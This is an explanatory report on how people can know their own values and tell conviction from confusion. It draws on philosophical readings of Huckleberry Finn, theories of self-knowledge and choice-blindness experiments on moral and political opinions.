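# Knowing whether one's values are right, and telling conviction from confusion

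## What does it mean to ask whether one holds the right values?

A person's values are the things that person treats as worth wanting, protecting or doing for their own sake, such as honesty, a sister's happiness or a reputation for cleverness. Values show in judgement, feeling and action together, so a single remark or deed seldom settles what someone's values are. Two branches of philosophy bear on the worry that one's values might be wrong. Theories of self-knowledge try to explain how people know their own minds. Moral epistemology, as Sayre-McCord (2013) describes it in *Epistemology, Moral*, is the study of whether people know anything about right and wrong, how they know it, and what they know.

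Asking whether one holds the right values involves three questions that are easily confused. The first is what one values, which is a question about oneself, and the true answer may be embarrassing. The second is whether the things one values deserve it, which is a question about those things. The third is how confident one is entitled to be in each of those answers, and the level of confidence can differ between them. A man who has lied for his friends for twenty years may be nearly certain that he puts loyalty before honesty, and have no idea whether he should.

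Being right also does not determine how confident one is entitled to be. Sayre-McCord distinguishes moral justification, which an action has when moral considerations favour it, from epistemic justification, which a belief has when the evidence favours it. A person can have good evidence that a practice is morally justified when it is not, or can act well without good evidence that she is doing so.

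Conviction here means firm acceptance of a value or a moral claim, though Immanuel Kant reserved the word for acceptance on grounds that hold for anyone who reasons. Confusion means taking a feeling, a habit or a mistake for a good reason without noticing. A person may be firmly convinced because they are confused, and since they haven't noticed the confusion, their conviction may not feel wrong to them.

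### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

The standard example of someone whose values conflict with his moral beliefs comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy of 13 or 14 from slave-owning Missouri, is drifting down the Mississippi with Jim, who has run away from his owner, Miss Watson. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to trouble him. He believes that helping a slave escape is theft, and Miss Watson never did him any harm. He decides to give Jim up and paddles for shore in a canoe. Two men hunting for runaway slaves stop him and ask whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says the man is white. He returns to the raft thinking he has done wrong out of weakness.

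Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, treats Huck's decision about whether to turn in Jim, who is escaping slavery, as a contest between sympathy and a bad morality, which sympathy wins. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, as distinct from a judgement about what one ought to do. Bennett finds the episode useful because all of Huck's principles and arguments favour giving Jim up: the rights of owners, what he owes Miss Watson, and Jim's plan to steal his own children from a man Huck has never met. Huck has no argument for protecting Jim, but when Jim calls him his only friend, he feels sick and paddles more slowly. It never occurs to him that his principles might be wrong, so he concludes that morality is too much trouble and that he will do whatever comes handiest.

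Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, thinks Huck's good deed is more than a lucky accident, because he acts for a good reason that he could not state. During his time with Jim, Huck has taken in a great deal of evidence that Jim is a person like himself. They share a language, superstitions, and much the same knowledge and ignorance, and at one point Huck is surprised to find himself apologising to Jim. He never concludes from this evidence that helping Jim is right, but it makes him reluctant to betray Jim, and betrayal would be wrong precisely because Jim is a person.

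Arpaly compares Huck with Ron, an invented extremist who would like to kill a woman called Tamara and refrains only because she is Jewish. Ron believes that killing Jews is wrong but that killing other people generally isn't. He wants to do right, and he correctly believes that he should not kill Tamara, but he deserves no credit for sparing her because his reason is morally irrelevant. Huck has better values than Ron, even though he has a lower opinion of himself than Ron does.

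Critics have since reread the novel and found Huck's case less clear. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to the last chapters, where Huck helps his friend Tom Sawyer keep Jim locked in a cabin for three weeks so that Tom can act out an escape from an adventure story, even though the boys could easily free him. Rats bite Jim repeatedly. He breaks his teeth on a piece of candlestick that the boys have hidden in his food, and Huck is delighted with how well it worked. Huck also never comes to doubt slavery, and instead decides that Jim must be "white inside". Clarke suggests that on the river Huck had grasped only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. This explains the lie to the slave hunters as well as Arpaly's account does, which makes it hard to infer a person's values from one admirable act.

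Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, raises a different doubt, about whether Huck believes he is doing wrong at all. When Twain performed the episode on a reading tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck, paddling ashore, "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". Holton concludes that Huck has no settled judgement at that moment for his action to go against. On his view, Huck keeps paddling because he had earlier resolved to see the thing through, and a resolution can outlast the judgement behind it. The added line is good evidence of how Twain later saw the scene but weaker evidence about the novel, where Huck says on his return that he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton has to read "wrong" here as wrong according to Huck's conscience, whose authority Huck is about to reject.

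Arpaly has replied that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly, and she seems to be right as far as separating the questions goes. On all these readings, Huck's moral principles are a bad guide to what he cares about, and what he cares about is better than those principles. The readings differ on how much better it is and how far Huck can see that.

### Desires, beliefs and commitments

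Whether Huck *values* Jim's freedom depends on what valuing involves. Some philosophers require a belief that the thing is good, and by that test he doesn't. A looser test seems preferable, because what people believe is good often differs from what they care about. Arpaly imagines Lisa, who cares deeply about Todd while believing that she shouldn't, or without being aware that she does. It is at least as common to believe something is good without caring much about it, as when two people sincerely endorse the same political cause but only one cares enough to go to the demonstration.

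Commitment also differs from valuing, because a person can promise or decide to stand by something for reasons that have little to do with valuing it. Huck's commitments, for example, would be a poor guide to his values. He promised Jim not to tell, later resolved to tell and set out to break the promise, and then failed to carry out the resolution.

A passing desire may be far more vivid than a value. Arpaly observes that a thirsty person may feel her desire for a soda more intensely than any concern for her friends, even though she cares about her friends more. Arpaly also gives the example of Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, whose diaries record frequent attacks of compassion for the regime's victims. He blamed them on fatigue and got over them with little effort. His compassion may have been real, but it did not change what he did.

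Roughly, then, a value is distinctive because it lasts and affects several parts of a life at once. Svavarsdóttir (2020) describes valuing something for its own sake as an attitude that grounds stable dispositions to act, feel, deliberate and pay attention. Arpaly offers similar signs of how much a person cares: what they feel, what they notice (the bird lover sees the bird on the roof), and how much it takes to stop them from acting. She calls these signs only modestly reliable. Severe depression, for example, can flatten a person's feelings without weakening the underlying concern.

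### Knowing one's values and having good ones

Under this definition of values, self-knowledge and correctness can combine in four ways. Arpaly's everyday characters, with a few details added, illustrate each one.

| | The values are good | The values are bad |
|---|---|---|
| **The person knows them** | A woman helps people in trouble, keeps at it through a depression, and would tell anyone who asked that their welfare matters to her. | A mother runs her grown son's life, says openly that keeping him under her direction matters most to her, and cannot see what could be wrong with that. |
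| **The person misjudges them** | A student waves a copy of Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping his classmates. | A man with liberal opinions believes that he values people of every race alike, and crosses the road when someone of another race appears. |

The table sorts particular values, so one person may well have values in every box. The cases also need different remedies. The student needs to understand himself better and could keep his values as they are. The mother already understands herself accurately, and more introspection would only confirm that understanding. The liberal is the most likely to go wrong without suspecting it, because his beliefs about race are correct and he assumes they show what he values.

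Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, is a monstrously extreme version of the mother's case. Bennett uses him to show that someone can hold wicked principles sincerely and find them as hard to live up to as decent ones. Bennett thought that Himmler felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it. Holton disagrees, because the speech that Bennett quotes also restricts decency to people "of our own blood", and Holton finds no evidence that Himmler felt anything for anyone else. The objection is persuasive, but it concerns Himmler's feelings rather than his knowledge of his own values, which he stated to his generals.

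Fewer people may belong in the student's box than in the liberal's. Holton argues that people like to think well of themselves, so someone who really acts for moral reasons has a strong motive to discover them and take the credit, while the documented cases of moral self-deception involve people who behave dubiously and persuade themselves that all is well. If Holton is right, people who suspect they have misjudged their own values should probably first consider whether they have judged them too favorably.

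It is much harder to tell which column one is in. Bennett points out that nobody can coherently call the moral principles they accept bad, just as nobody can coherently say that they believe something and that it is false. Yet he has no doubt that some of his beliefs are false, and he expects that his morality could change in ways he would later be glad of. He therefore recommends exposing principles to pressure, including pressure from sympathy. The poet Wilfred Owen went to the First World War an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw there turned him into something close to a pacifist. Bennett does not think that sympathy should always win. He believes it was right to fight the Second World War, whatever one felt at particular horrors. Clarke adds that principles can shape the very sympathies that are supposed to correct them, as Huck's did. When Jim talks of stealing his children out of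 slavery, Huck feels for their owner and not for the children.

### What "right" could mean

So far, this report has used the word "right" without defining it. One might say that values are right when their objects deserve them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes a family of theories based on this idea, which hold that to be valuable is to be a fitting object of some favourable attitude. But that leaves open what makes an attitude fitting. The three main answers differ on what a person with bad values gets wrong.

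Moral realists hold that there are moral facts, and that a moral claim is true when it matches them, regardless of anyone's attitudes. People can then be wrong about morality in the same way they can be wrong about geography. On this view, Huck's belief that he was stealing from Miss Watson was false, and it would have been false even if everyone in America had shared it. Realism therefore allows that everybody might be mistaken, even after the most careful reflection. But realists have difficulty explaining how anyone discovers moral facts, since people can't see or touch goodness.

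Another answer appeals to an idealised self, the person one would be with full information, coherent attitudes and sound reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* groups such views as ideal decision theories. On this view, one's values are mistaken if they differ from those one's idealised self would endorse. Huck is a promising case because he already had most of the evidence about Jim and only had to think it through. The view also gives people a way to address possible error, by learning more and removing contradictions.

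A well-known argument by the philosopher G. E. Moore challenges this view. A person who knows that something is pleasant, or that they desire to desire it, can still sensibly ask whether it is good, and the same seems true of whatever an idealised self would endorse. As Sayre-McCord notes, the argument counts against treating "good" and "what an idealised self would endorse" as synonyms, but leaves open that they always apply to the same things.

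Noncognitivists hold that a moral judgement expresses an attitude or a standard and does not describe anything. For A. J. Ayer, telling someone that he acted wrongly in stealing money states only that he stole it, and adds the speaker's disapproval. This view is attractive partly because moral judgements seem to move people to act. Smith (1989) sets out the puzzle that such judgements look like beliefs and appear to have a necessary connection with motivation, yet motivation seems to require desire. Ayer's view removes the puzzle by denying that moral judgements are beliefs. Values then cannot be false, but one can still criticise them as unreasonable or inappropriate. Later noncognitivists have tried to keep as much of ordinary moral talk as they can. Allan Gibbard analyses moral judgement as the acceptance of norms, and Simon Blackburn defends the practice of treating moral claims as if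 they were true or false. On such a view, calling one's earlier values mistaken means rejecting them by the standards one now accepts. Bennett's definition of a bad morality as one whose principles he deeply disapproves of would suit a noncognitivist well.

The choice among the three accounts makes little practical difference for Huck, because all of them allow us to say that his conscience misled him. Himmler is a harder case. Suppose his values had survived full information and perfect consistency. A realist can still say he was wrong about what matters. A noncognitivist can say so too, but would be condemning him by a standard he did not share. Someone who measures values by the agent's own idealised self has to say either that no such Himmler is possible, because better information or reasoning would have changed him, or that he was making no mistake.

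## Can people learn what they value by looking inward?

People need to know what their values are before they can ask whether those values are right. Suppose the man who has lied for his friends for twenty years asks himself, "Do I value loyalty above honesty?" Philosophers describe three methods he might use to answer. In inner observation, he looks for the answer among his thoughts and feelings, as though he were observing them. In transparency, he thinks about loyalty and honesty and sees which seems to him to matter more. In self-interpretation, he treats his feelings and past conduct as evidence and works out what would explain them best.

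His question is harder than the ones philosophers of self-knowledge usually discuss. Cassam's *Knowing Yourself*, a chapter of his book *Self-Knowledge for Humans* (2014), contrasts trivial self-knowledge, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks, with substantial self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's character, values, emotions and abilities. Substantial self-knowledge takes effort, other people can reasonably challenge it, and it is often influenced by how one likes to see oneself. A method that works well for trivial self-knowledge could therefore fail for knowledge of one's values. Cassam treats the difference as a matter of degree, and complains that other philosophers have mostly studied the trivial kind. He quotes Peter Carruthers's warning, in the preface to a book on self-knowledge, that the book will disappoint anyone hoping to learn about their strengths,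 weaknesses and enduring character.

### Observing one's own mind

John Locke thought that people have an "internal Sense", which perceives the mind much as eyesight perceives the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) describes modern versions of the idea, in which a mechanism scans a mental state, such as a belief, and produces a further belief that one is in that state. The person doesn't need to know how the mechanism works, as long as it is reliable. Because the mental state and the further belief are linked by ordinary causation, the mechanism could misfire. One defender, David Armstrong, thought that in principle it could also detect somebody else's mental states.

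Suppose the man thinks about his friends and notices warmth, then thinks about lying and notices unease. He is probably right that he has these feelings. But a value lasts for years and affects what a person does, feels and notices, and he can't see any of that in a momentary feeling. Paul Boghossian raised a general version of this problem in 1989. Wanting lemonade consists partly in a tendency to go to the refrigerator if one believes there is lemonade in it, and it is hard to see how anyone could observe that tendency just by inspecting their present state of mind. The problem is especially hard for the man because he is asking how he ranks two values. Valuing loyalty above honesty largely means being ready to give up honesty when the two conflict, and they don't conflict while he is sitting and thinking about them.

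Someone who believes in inner sense can reply that the mechanism needn't rely on feelings, because it might copy a stored attitude directly, as it supposedly copies a belief. That would work if the man's mind stored his ranking as a single item, but the ranking seems more likely to consist of many habits of feeling and choice, which no single scan would pick up.

In a different, well-known objection, Sydney Shoemaker argued that if people knew their minds by something like eyesight, a rational person could be blind to their own beliefs, which he thought impossible. Amy Kind replied that even if rational people always have self-knowledge, they may still get it through inner sense. Her reply defends the theory against Shoemaker, but it doesn't help the man, who still has only a report of how he feels at the moment.

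### Thinking about the thing itself

Gareth Evans pointed out in 1982 that people often answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the subject of the belief rather than examining their own minds. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about international politics, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. Philosophers call this the transparency method because you look through the belief to what it is about.

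Alex Byrne turned Evans's observation into a rule: from "p", infer "I believe that p". Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, breaks it into two steps. You try to determine whether p is true, and if you conclude that it is, you come to believe that you believe it. The premise seems to give little support to the conclusion, since many things are true that nobody believes, and Matthew Boyle objects that the inference could not seem reasonable to the person making it. Byrne's defence is that nobody can reason from a premise without believing it, so anyone who infers from p that they believe p is right. Gertler gives the example of looking out of the window and wrongly judging that it is raining. Your belief about the weather is false, but you are right that you believe it is raining. The conclusion would also be true if the premise were a wild guess.

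The rule changes the man's question to "Does loyalty matter more than honesty?" He thinks about a friend who had nobody else to turn to, and about the people he has deceived, and concludes that loyalty matters more. He then infers that he believes this. He can hardly be wrong about what he believes, since he has just reached that conclusion, but he might have reached it by reasoning badly or flattering himself.

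Cassam has an example of this too, although he uses it for another purpose. Oliver believes that government agents blew up the World Trade Center in 2001. The *Review of Self-Knowledge for Humans by Quassim Cassam* (2016) points out that Oliver can go over the evidence in his usual biased way, conclude that the government did it, and so learn what he believes. In the same way, a mother who wants to direct her grown son's life could learn that she thinks she ought to direct it.

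People can therefore use the method to learn what they are committed to, but not whether the commitment is right. This limit is easy to miss with values, because the man follows the method by considering whether loyalty deserves to come first, which is also the question of whether his values are correct. He may finish equally sure that he believes loyalty matters more and that it does matter more. Byrne's rule guarantees only that he is right about what he believes, so his confidence that loyalty matters more should depend on how good his reasons were.

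### Whether asking creates the answer

Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, distinguish asking whether to believe something from asking whether one already believes it. When a president announces that another country is hiding weapons, listeners can decide whether to believe him only by considering whether the country is hiding weapons. Whether they already believed it is a separate question. This leads to an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to them: someone who considers the prospects of a third world war may form a new belief on the spot, and so learn nothing about what they believed beforehand. They can't avoid this by resolving to draw no new conclusions, since they would already have to know which conclusions they had drawn.

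Gertler compares the method to a silly way of finding out whether your toes are wiggling. You try to wiggle them, and if you succeed, you report that they are. The report is true, but you can't learn from it whether they were wiggling before you tried.

Defenders of transparency reply that they were trying to explain how people can know their own beliefs in a way nobody else can, and that a new belief is still a belief. The man now believes that loyalty matters more, and he knows he believes it. This reply seems good enough for opinions about the weather, where people usually want to know only what someone thinks at present, but it is less satisfying for values. The man wanted to know what he has been living by for twenty years, and an opinion he formed this afternoon may have little to do with that.

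Thinking about reasons can also push an opinion in a particular direction. Gertler imagines Lucy, who has long expected to marry her partner Schroeder. When someone asks her about the relationship's future, she happens to be worried about money, so she thinks of his poor prospects as a pianist and answers that she doubts they'll ever marry. Her reasons for expecting the marriage may have been better, but they were harder to put into words. After saying so, she may even come to believe that they won't marry.

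One precaution is to rely only on what one already has in mind. Most people have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they say no at once, which suggests that they didn't have to make up their minds. Similarly, the man's first answer, before he starts weighing arguments, may be a better guide to his standing opinion than what he thinks an hour later. Gertler argues that anyone who takes this precaution is no longer looking purely outward, because they have to keep what they already thought separate from anything new. She compares them to a diner who is asked whether he can see in a mirror who is sitting behind him. If he turned round, he would find out who it was and spoil his answer.

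The precaution fails when the standing attitude doesn't respond to evidence. Gertler's example is Nick, who learned as a child that spilling salt brings bad luck. He now knows that this is superstition and says so when asked, but whenever he spills salt, he feels a sense of doom and has to throw a pinch over his shoulder. He will never discover this attitude by thinking about whether salt causes misfortune, but he can discover it by picturing the salt falling and noticing his foreboding, which is a way of looking inward. Some philosophers deny that such an attitude is a belief. That dispute matters less for values, since feelings and actions count towards what someone values whether or not they come from a belief.

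### From beliefs to desires and values

Byrne's rule gives people knowledge of their beliefs, but people can believe that something is good without caring about it. Extending the rule to desires would therefore bring it closer to values, and Byrne attempts this in *Knowing What I Want*. He grants that it may be foolish to ask a stranger on a bus how he knows that he wants to go to the movies, but thinks that philosophers ought to have an answer.

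People could try to learn what they want by asking "Is this good?" instead of "Do I want this?" *Judgment Internalism* gives the example of a hotel breakfast. You compare the fruit, cereal, toast and porridge for health, taste and how filling they are, conclude that toast would be best, and so know that you want toast. This works only if judging something good brings some desire for it. *Judgment Internalism* argues that it does in rational people, with exceptions for weakness of will and depression. Its main argument is that such a connection would best explain why the method works. This assumes that the method works at least for desires, so it can't settle doubts about whether the method works for values.

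The exceptions also seem fairly common. Cassam points out that people fear spiders while knowing there is no reason to, and want another martini while thinking they shouldn't. Christopher Peacocke describes a professor who judges that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but whose hiring decisions show she doesn't really think so. Cassam's reviewer suggests that the professor may be a borderline case, since she did judge the degrees equal when the question came up. Even so, if she wanted to know how much she valued fairness to foreign applicants, her sincere opinion of their degrees would mislead her.

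Huckleberry Finn would do worse. If he asked himself whether it was good for Jim to go free, he would answer that it was theft, and conclude that he did not value Jim's freedom. If Arpaly's reading of him is right, that conclusion would be wrong, even though he had described his moral beliefs accurately.

The way people talk also suggests that beliefs and values differ here. Nick could truthfully say, "Spilling salt doesn't bring bad luck, but I believe that it does", though it sounds absurd and Gertler has to explain how he could mean it. "Honesty matters more than loyalty, but I care more about loyalty" sounds like an ordinary admission of a fault. Some philosophers conclude that people know their own minds in several ways, suited to different kinds of mental state. The man could then know his moral opinions through transparency but have learned his values some other way.

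### Katherine and the second child

In *Knowing What One Wants*, Krista Lawlor (2009) says she thinks philosophers have paid too little attention to how people find out what they want. She separates the question of what to want from the question of what one does want, since the two are often confused. Her main example is Katherine, a young mother who is watching her son sleep when she hears the words "have another" in her head and is startled. Katherine can't tell whether she has just answered a question she had been considering for some time or has only now realised that there is a question.

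From then on, Katherine notices that she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn while putting away clothes her son has outgrown. When an acquaintance announces a pregnancy, she feels something that could be envy. She tries saying "I want another child" to see whether it leaves her feeling settled. If it does, she may stop there. Lawlor thinks it probably won't, because Katherine has already been wistful about her son's growing up for months. She could say that she doesn't know, or that she both wants a child and doesn't, but neither answer tends to last. Other people will ask which she wants more, and she will ask herself too. If she never decides, she will eventually feel pressure to describe a desire that fits what she did, such as having wanted a child but not enough.

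Katherine can also test the thought. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she imagines a newborn baby in her arms, notices that she feels happy, and infers that she wants another child. Lawlor calls this causal self-interpretation, because Katherine is working out what causes her reactions. A desire for a child would explain her happiness, but so would missing her son's first months, which another baby would not bring back. She would learn more by also imagining parts of the future unrelated to those months, such as having two teenagers in the house. Psychologists have some evidence that vivid imagining can uncover motives people were unaware of. However, Gertler points out in *Critical notice of Quassim Cassam, Self-Knowledge for Humans* that the experiments were about playing a competitive video game, which probably stirs up less emotion than the prospect of a child.

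Carruthers takes self-interpretation further than Lawlor does. He holds that people read their own minds with the same system that evolved for dealing with others, and that they have no separate faculty for self-knowledge. On his account, they interpret their inner speech, images and feelings using what they know of the situation. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle had earlier compared this to eavesdropping on oneself. On such a view, the man has an advantage over his friends in judging what he values, because only he can hear his silent monologues, but he still has to interpret them.

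To apply the method, he would start with an awkward case, such as a friend who has been stealing from an employer and asks him to say that they spent a certain evening together. The man imagines agreeing, then refusing, and notices which he dreads more. If he dreads refusing more, he still has to explain the dread, which might come from loyalty or from a fear of quarrels. He can try to separate the two by imagining that the friend would never find out who had refused to help. If the dread disappears, he was probably worried about the quarrel. His twenty years of lying need interpreting in the same way, since a timid man might have much the same record as a loyal one.

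Cassam argues that people normally learn their values by inference of this sort. He begins with character, using the example of a man called Woody. Woody feels dismay and irritation when he pictures his teenagers' bedrooms, and when he remembers leaving his desk untidy, he wants to go back and tidy it. He infers that he cares about tidiness. He needs a further inference to conclude that he is fastidious, because he has to know what fastidiousness is and decide whether he cares enough to qualify.

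For values, Cassam's example is the British politician Tony Benn, who asked in an early diary, "Am I a socialist?" Cassam takes him to have been asking what he cared about and how he thought, rather than whether he agreed with a list of socialist doctrines. How Benn lived would not have settled the question. Friedrich Engels drank heavily and enjoyed the good things in life, yet it would be hard to argue that he wasn't a socialist. Someone with bad values can also behave well, as with Cassam's instinctive racist, whose conduct towards other races is beyond reproach but who feels moral solidarity only with his own.

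Cassam's reviewer hesitates to call such feelings evidence. A footprint is separate from the person who left it, but missing Juliet when she is away is part of Romeo's love for her. The reviewer suggests that Romeo infers the whole from a part. The man could be doing the same, since his dread of deserting a friend may be part of his loyalty. He still has to check that he has identified the feeling correctly, because a dread of quarrels would not be part of his loyalty.

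### Discovering values and deciding on them

Richard Moran thinks accounts of this kind leave out what is distinctive about a person's relation to their own attitudes. People form beliefs and intentions for reasons and are responsible for them, rather than simply finding them in themselves as they find itches. As Lawlor explains his view, someone who wonders whether she fears unemployment should ordinarily ask whether unemployment is something to fear. When she makes up her mind that it is, she has the fear and knows that she has it.

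Other philosophers make a similar point about commitments. Akeel Bilgrami holds that having a commitment involves being prepared to criticise oneself for failing to live up to it, so nobody could have one without believing they had it. Victoria McGeer says that people are good at predicting their own conduct partly because, once they have said what they want, they can make it true by how they act. If these philosophers are right, the man does not need to search through his past, because he can decide to put his friends first and will know that he has decided.

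This seems right about decisions, but someone can decide to put a value first without yet holding it. Huck knew he had resolved to give Jim up, but he had no idea what he would do when the slave hunters questioned him. If the man resolves today to put loyalty first, he knows what he has committed to, but he will have to wait to find out whether he keeps to it and whether he comes to care about loyalty as well as feel bound by it.

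Moran also objects to treating one's own values as data. Suppose a therapist convinces a patient that he wants revenge, although the patient sees no reason to want it. Moran accepts that the patient may know about his desire, but says he is estranged from it, because he knows of it only as he might know of someone else's. A person who learned of all their values in this way would be estranged from all of them. If a friend in trouble asked, "Can I count on you?", such a person would consult their record and reply that they had generally proved reliable. That reply offers only a prediction, and the friend, who was asking for a promise, might reasonably be hurt.

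Cassam replies that knowledge of character and values is hard to get, and that deliberating about what one ought to care about often won't provide it. Woody can't learn that he is fastidious by considering whether tidiness is worth caring about. Relying on evidence doesn't make him a passive observer of himself, either. Cassam borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor, in which someone feels bad about what he has done and wonders whether he feels remorse or embarrassment. He asks himself whether the act was wrong, decides that it was, and concludes that he feels remorse. Later he decides that it wasn't wrong after all, and the remorse fades. By thinking about whether the act was wrong, he both learns what he feels and changes it. Katherine's case is a further difficulty for Moran, since she relies on evidence throughout and the desire she finds may be entirely her own.

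Even so, Moran seems right about someone who stops at the evidence. Once Nick has noticed that he dreads spilled salt, he can try to get rid of the superstition. Likewise, the man who discovers that he has always put loyalty first can ask whether he was right to, and he can't learn that from his record.

Introspection may also provide poorer evidence than it seems to. Gertler warns that conscious reflection is an unreliable guide to deep-seated traits, and that people often understand themselves better by ignoring their inner promptings and considering how they have behaved. But people also misread their behaviour, by inventing reasons for it and overlooking the influence of circumstances. When people act on tendencies they are unaware of, their spouse or close friends can usually predict the action better than they can.

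## How accurate are people's reports of their own values?

Psychologists have no independent record of anyone's values to check a report against, so they test such reports indirectly. They may secretly change a person's answer and see whether the person objects, influence a choice and ask for the reason behind it, or ask people how they would act and then put them in the situation. People make striking mistakes in all of these experiments, but it is less obvious that the mistakes are about what they value.

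### Defending the opposite answer

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people walking through a Swedish park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. One group rated general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare before their personal integrity. The other group rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether governments should monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

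The survey used a conjuring trick to reverse the meaning of statements participants had already answered. The original statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper covering part of the first page. When a participant folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing reversed versions of the statements. Someone who had agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden would turn back to find their mark beside a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three answers, two of which now appeared beside reversed statements, and checked each one with a question such as "so you do agree that...?"

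People who rated principles caught 33.8% of the reversals on the spot, and said in the debriefing that another 10.6% had felt wrong. People who rated current issues caught 48.6% on the spot and reported another 1.4% in the debriefing. The paper also gives combined totals, but they don't add up. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Those who caught one said they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

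Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched outcome "choice blindness". The same laboratory first demonstrated it in 2005 with photographs of faces. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations people gave after missing a switch, and judged which side each one supported. For 53% of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the original answer. Philosophers and psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a reason that was not the real cause of their judgement. Confabulation is usually hard to prove, but here a person's reasons for permitting surveillance can't have been why they wanted to forbid it a few minutes earlier.

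The participants were not simply indifferent, since the reversals they missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at catching reversals than anyone else. Those who agreed or disagreed strongly with a particular statement caught more, but they still missed 31.4% of the reversals when they had chosen 1 or 9. Hall and colleagues point out that the trick moved extreme answers furthest, turning a 9 into a 1 but a 6 only into a 4. People may therefore have caught more of the extreme reversals because the change was larger, not because their opinions were firmer.

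### How long the new answers last

Because the experimenters revealed the trick immediately afterwards, they couldn't tell whether anyone's opinion had really changed. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) waited a week before revealing it. In two experiments with a total of 372 people, participants rated 12 political proposals on a tablet, which then showed them four of their ratings, two of them moved to the other side of the scale. Half of the participants only had to confirm each rating, and the other half also had to explain it. Participants could correct a rating by pressing a button, and they corrected about half of the altered ones. They rated the same proposals again on paper a few minutes later and after about a week.

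At the first retest, ratings the tablet had altered had moved on average 12 or 13 points further towards the false answer, on a 100-point scale, than unaltered ratings. After a week the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. When participants had accepted an altered rating, their answer a week later was on the opposite side from their original one in 41% of cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second, compared with 12% and 17% for unaltered ratings. People who accept an altered rating may have had weaker opinions already, which would exaggerate the gap between these percentages. The average shifts don't have this problem, because the tablet altered ratings at random.

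Strandberg and colleagues also conclude that people changed their minds more when they had to give reasons, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The difference appears only among the altered ratings that people accepted. Participants who had to explain themselves corrected about ten percentage points more of the altered ratings, so the ones they still accepted may have been the ones they cared least about. Across all the altered ratings, explaining had no statistically significant effect on how much people changed their minds in either experiment. People who talked for longer in defence of a false answer did not shift further either.

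With faces, the change does not seem to last. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues asked 32 people in Singapore which of two faces was more attractive, and sometimes presented the rejected face as the chosen one. Participants' ratings that day shifted towards the face they had supposedly chosen. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the effect had gone.

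In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' answers during a Swedish election campaign so that the voters appeared to belong to the opposite political camp. The voters detected no more than 22% of the altered answers, and some became more open to voting for the other side. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people in the United States see themselves as more open to the rival candidate, at least for the moment.

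Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, tried to repeat the Swedish result just before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Three magicians posing as researchers interviewed 56 people in Buenos Aires, who caught 40% of the altered answers. The interviewers then told them that their answers put them closer to the candidate they opposed. None of those who had named a candidate switched. In an online version, which 3,106 people completed, participants caught 45% of the alterations. About 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of those with unaltered answers, a difference that could easily be chance. Argentine voters were sharply divided over the outgoing government, and some told the interviewers that their feelings would never let them vote for the other party. They accepted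 false accounts of their opinions on particular policies without taking these as a reason to change sides.

### Do people really miss the switch?

Most of these experimenters counted a switch as unnoticed if the participant didn't mention it. But people who notice a switch may keep quiet for many reasons, including politeness and thinking the computer has made a mistake. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) investigated how many people notice without saying so. In their first experiment, 41 people each chose the more beautiful of two photographs 30 times. Eight of those times, the computer then showed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it.

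Participants objected to 56.4% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards the experimenters explained the swaps and showed participants a sheet of all the pairs. Participants then identified 115 of the 135 swaps they had let pass. The ten people who had never objected identified nearly seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of the ten said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Eight said they had made up reasons for the picture in front of them, which makes their explanations look more like attempts to oblige the experimenter than like confabulation.

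Someone might have worked out the swaps only when they saw the sheet, by remembering which picture they had defended and realising that they preferred the other. The experimenters also tracked participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened at swaps they let pass as well as at those they reported, which makes this explanation less likely.

This is a serious criticism of the face and photograph experiments. Taya and colleagues had already seen signs of this. Only 12 of their 32 participants objected to a swap at the time, but 26 later said that they must have been in a group whose choices had been switched (all 32 were). It is less clear that the criticism applies to moral opinions, since Grassi and colleagues didn't test any. In the Swedish park, participants who had rated current issues hardly ever said in the debriefing that something had seemed wrong, although they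 had several chances to. But admitting it would have been awkward for anyone who had just argued against their own view.

The Argentine data suggest that people may partly notice an alteration they don't report. The online participants rated their confidence in each answer after seeing it again. When they missed an alteration, their confidence averaged 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for genuine answers of similar strength. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. Participants may also have felt a slight doubt and not thought it worth mentioning.

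### Reasons people give for their choices

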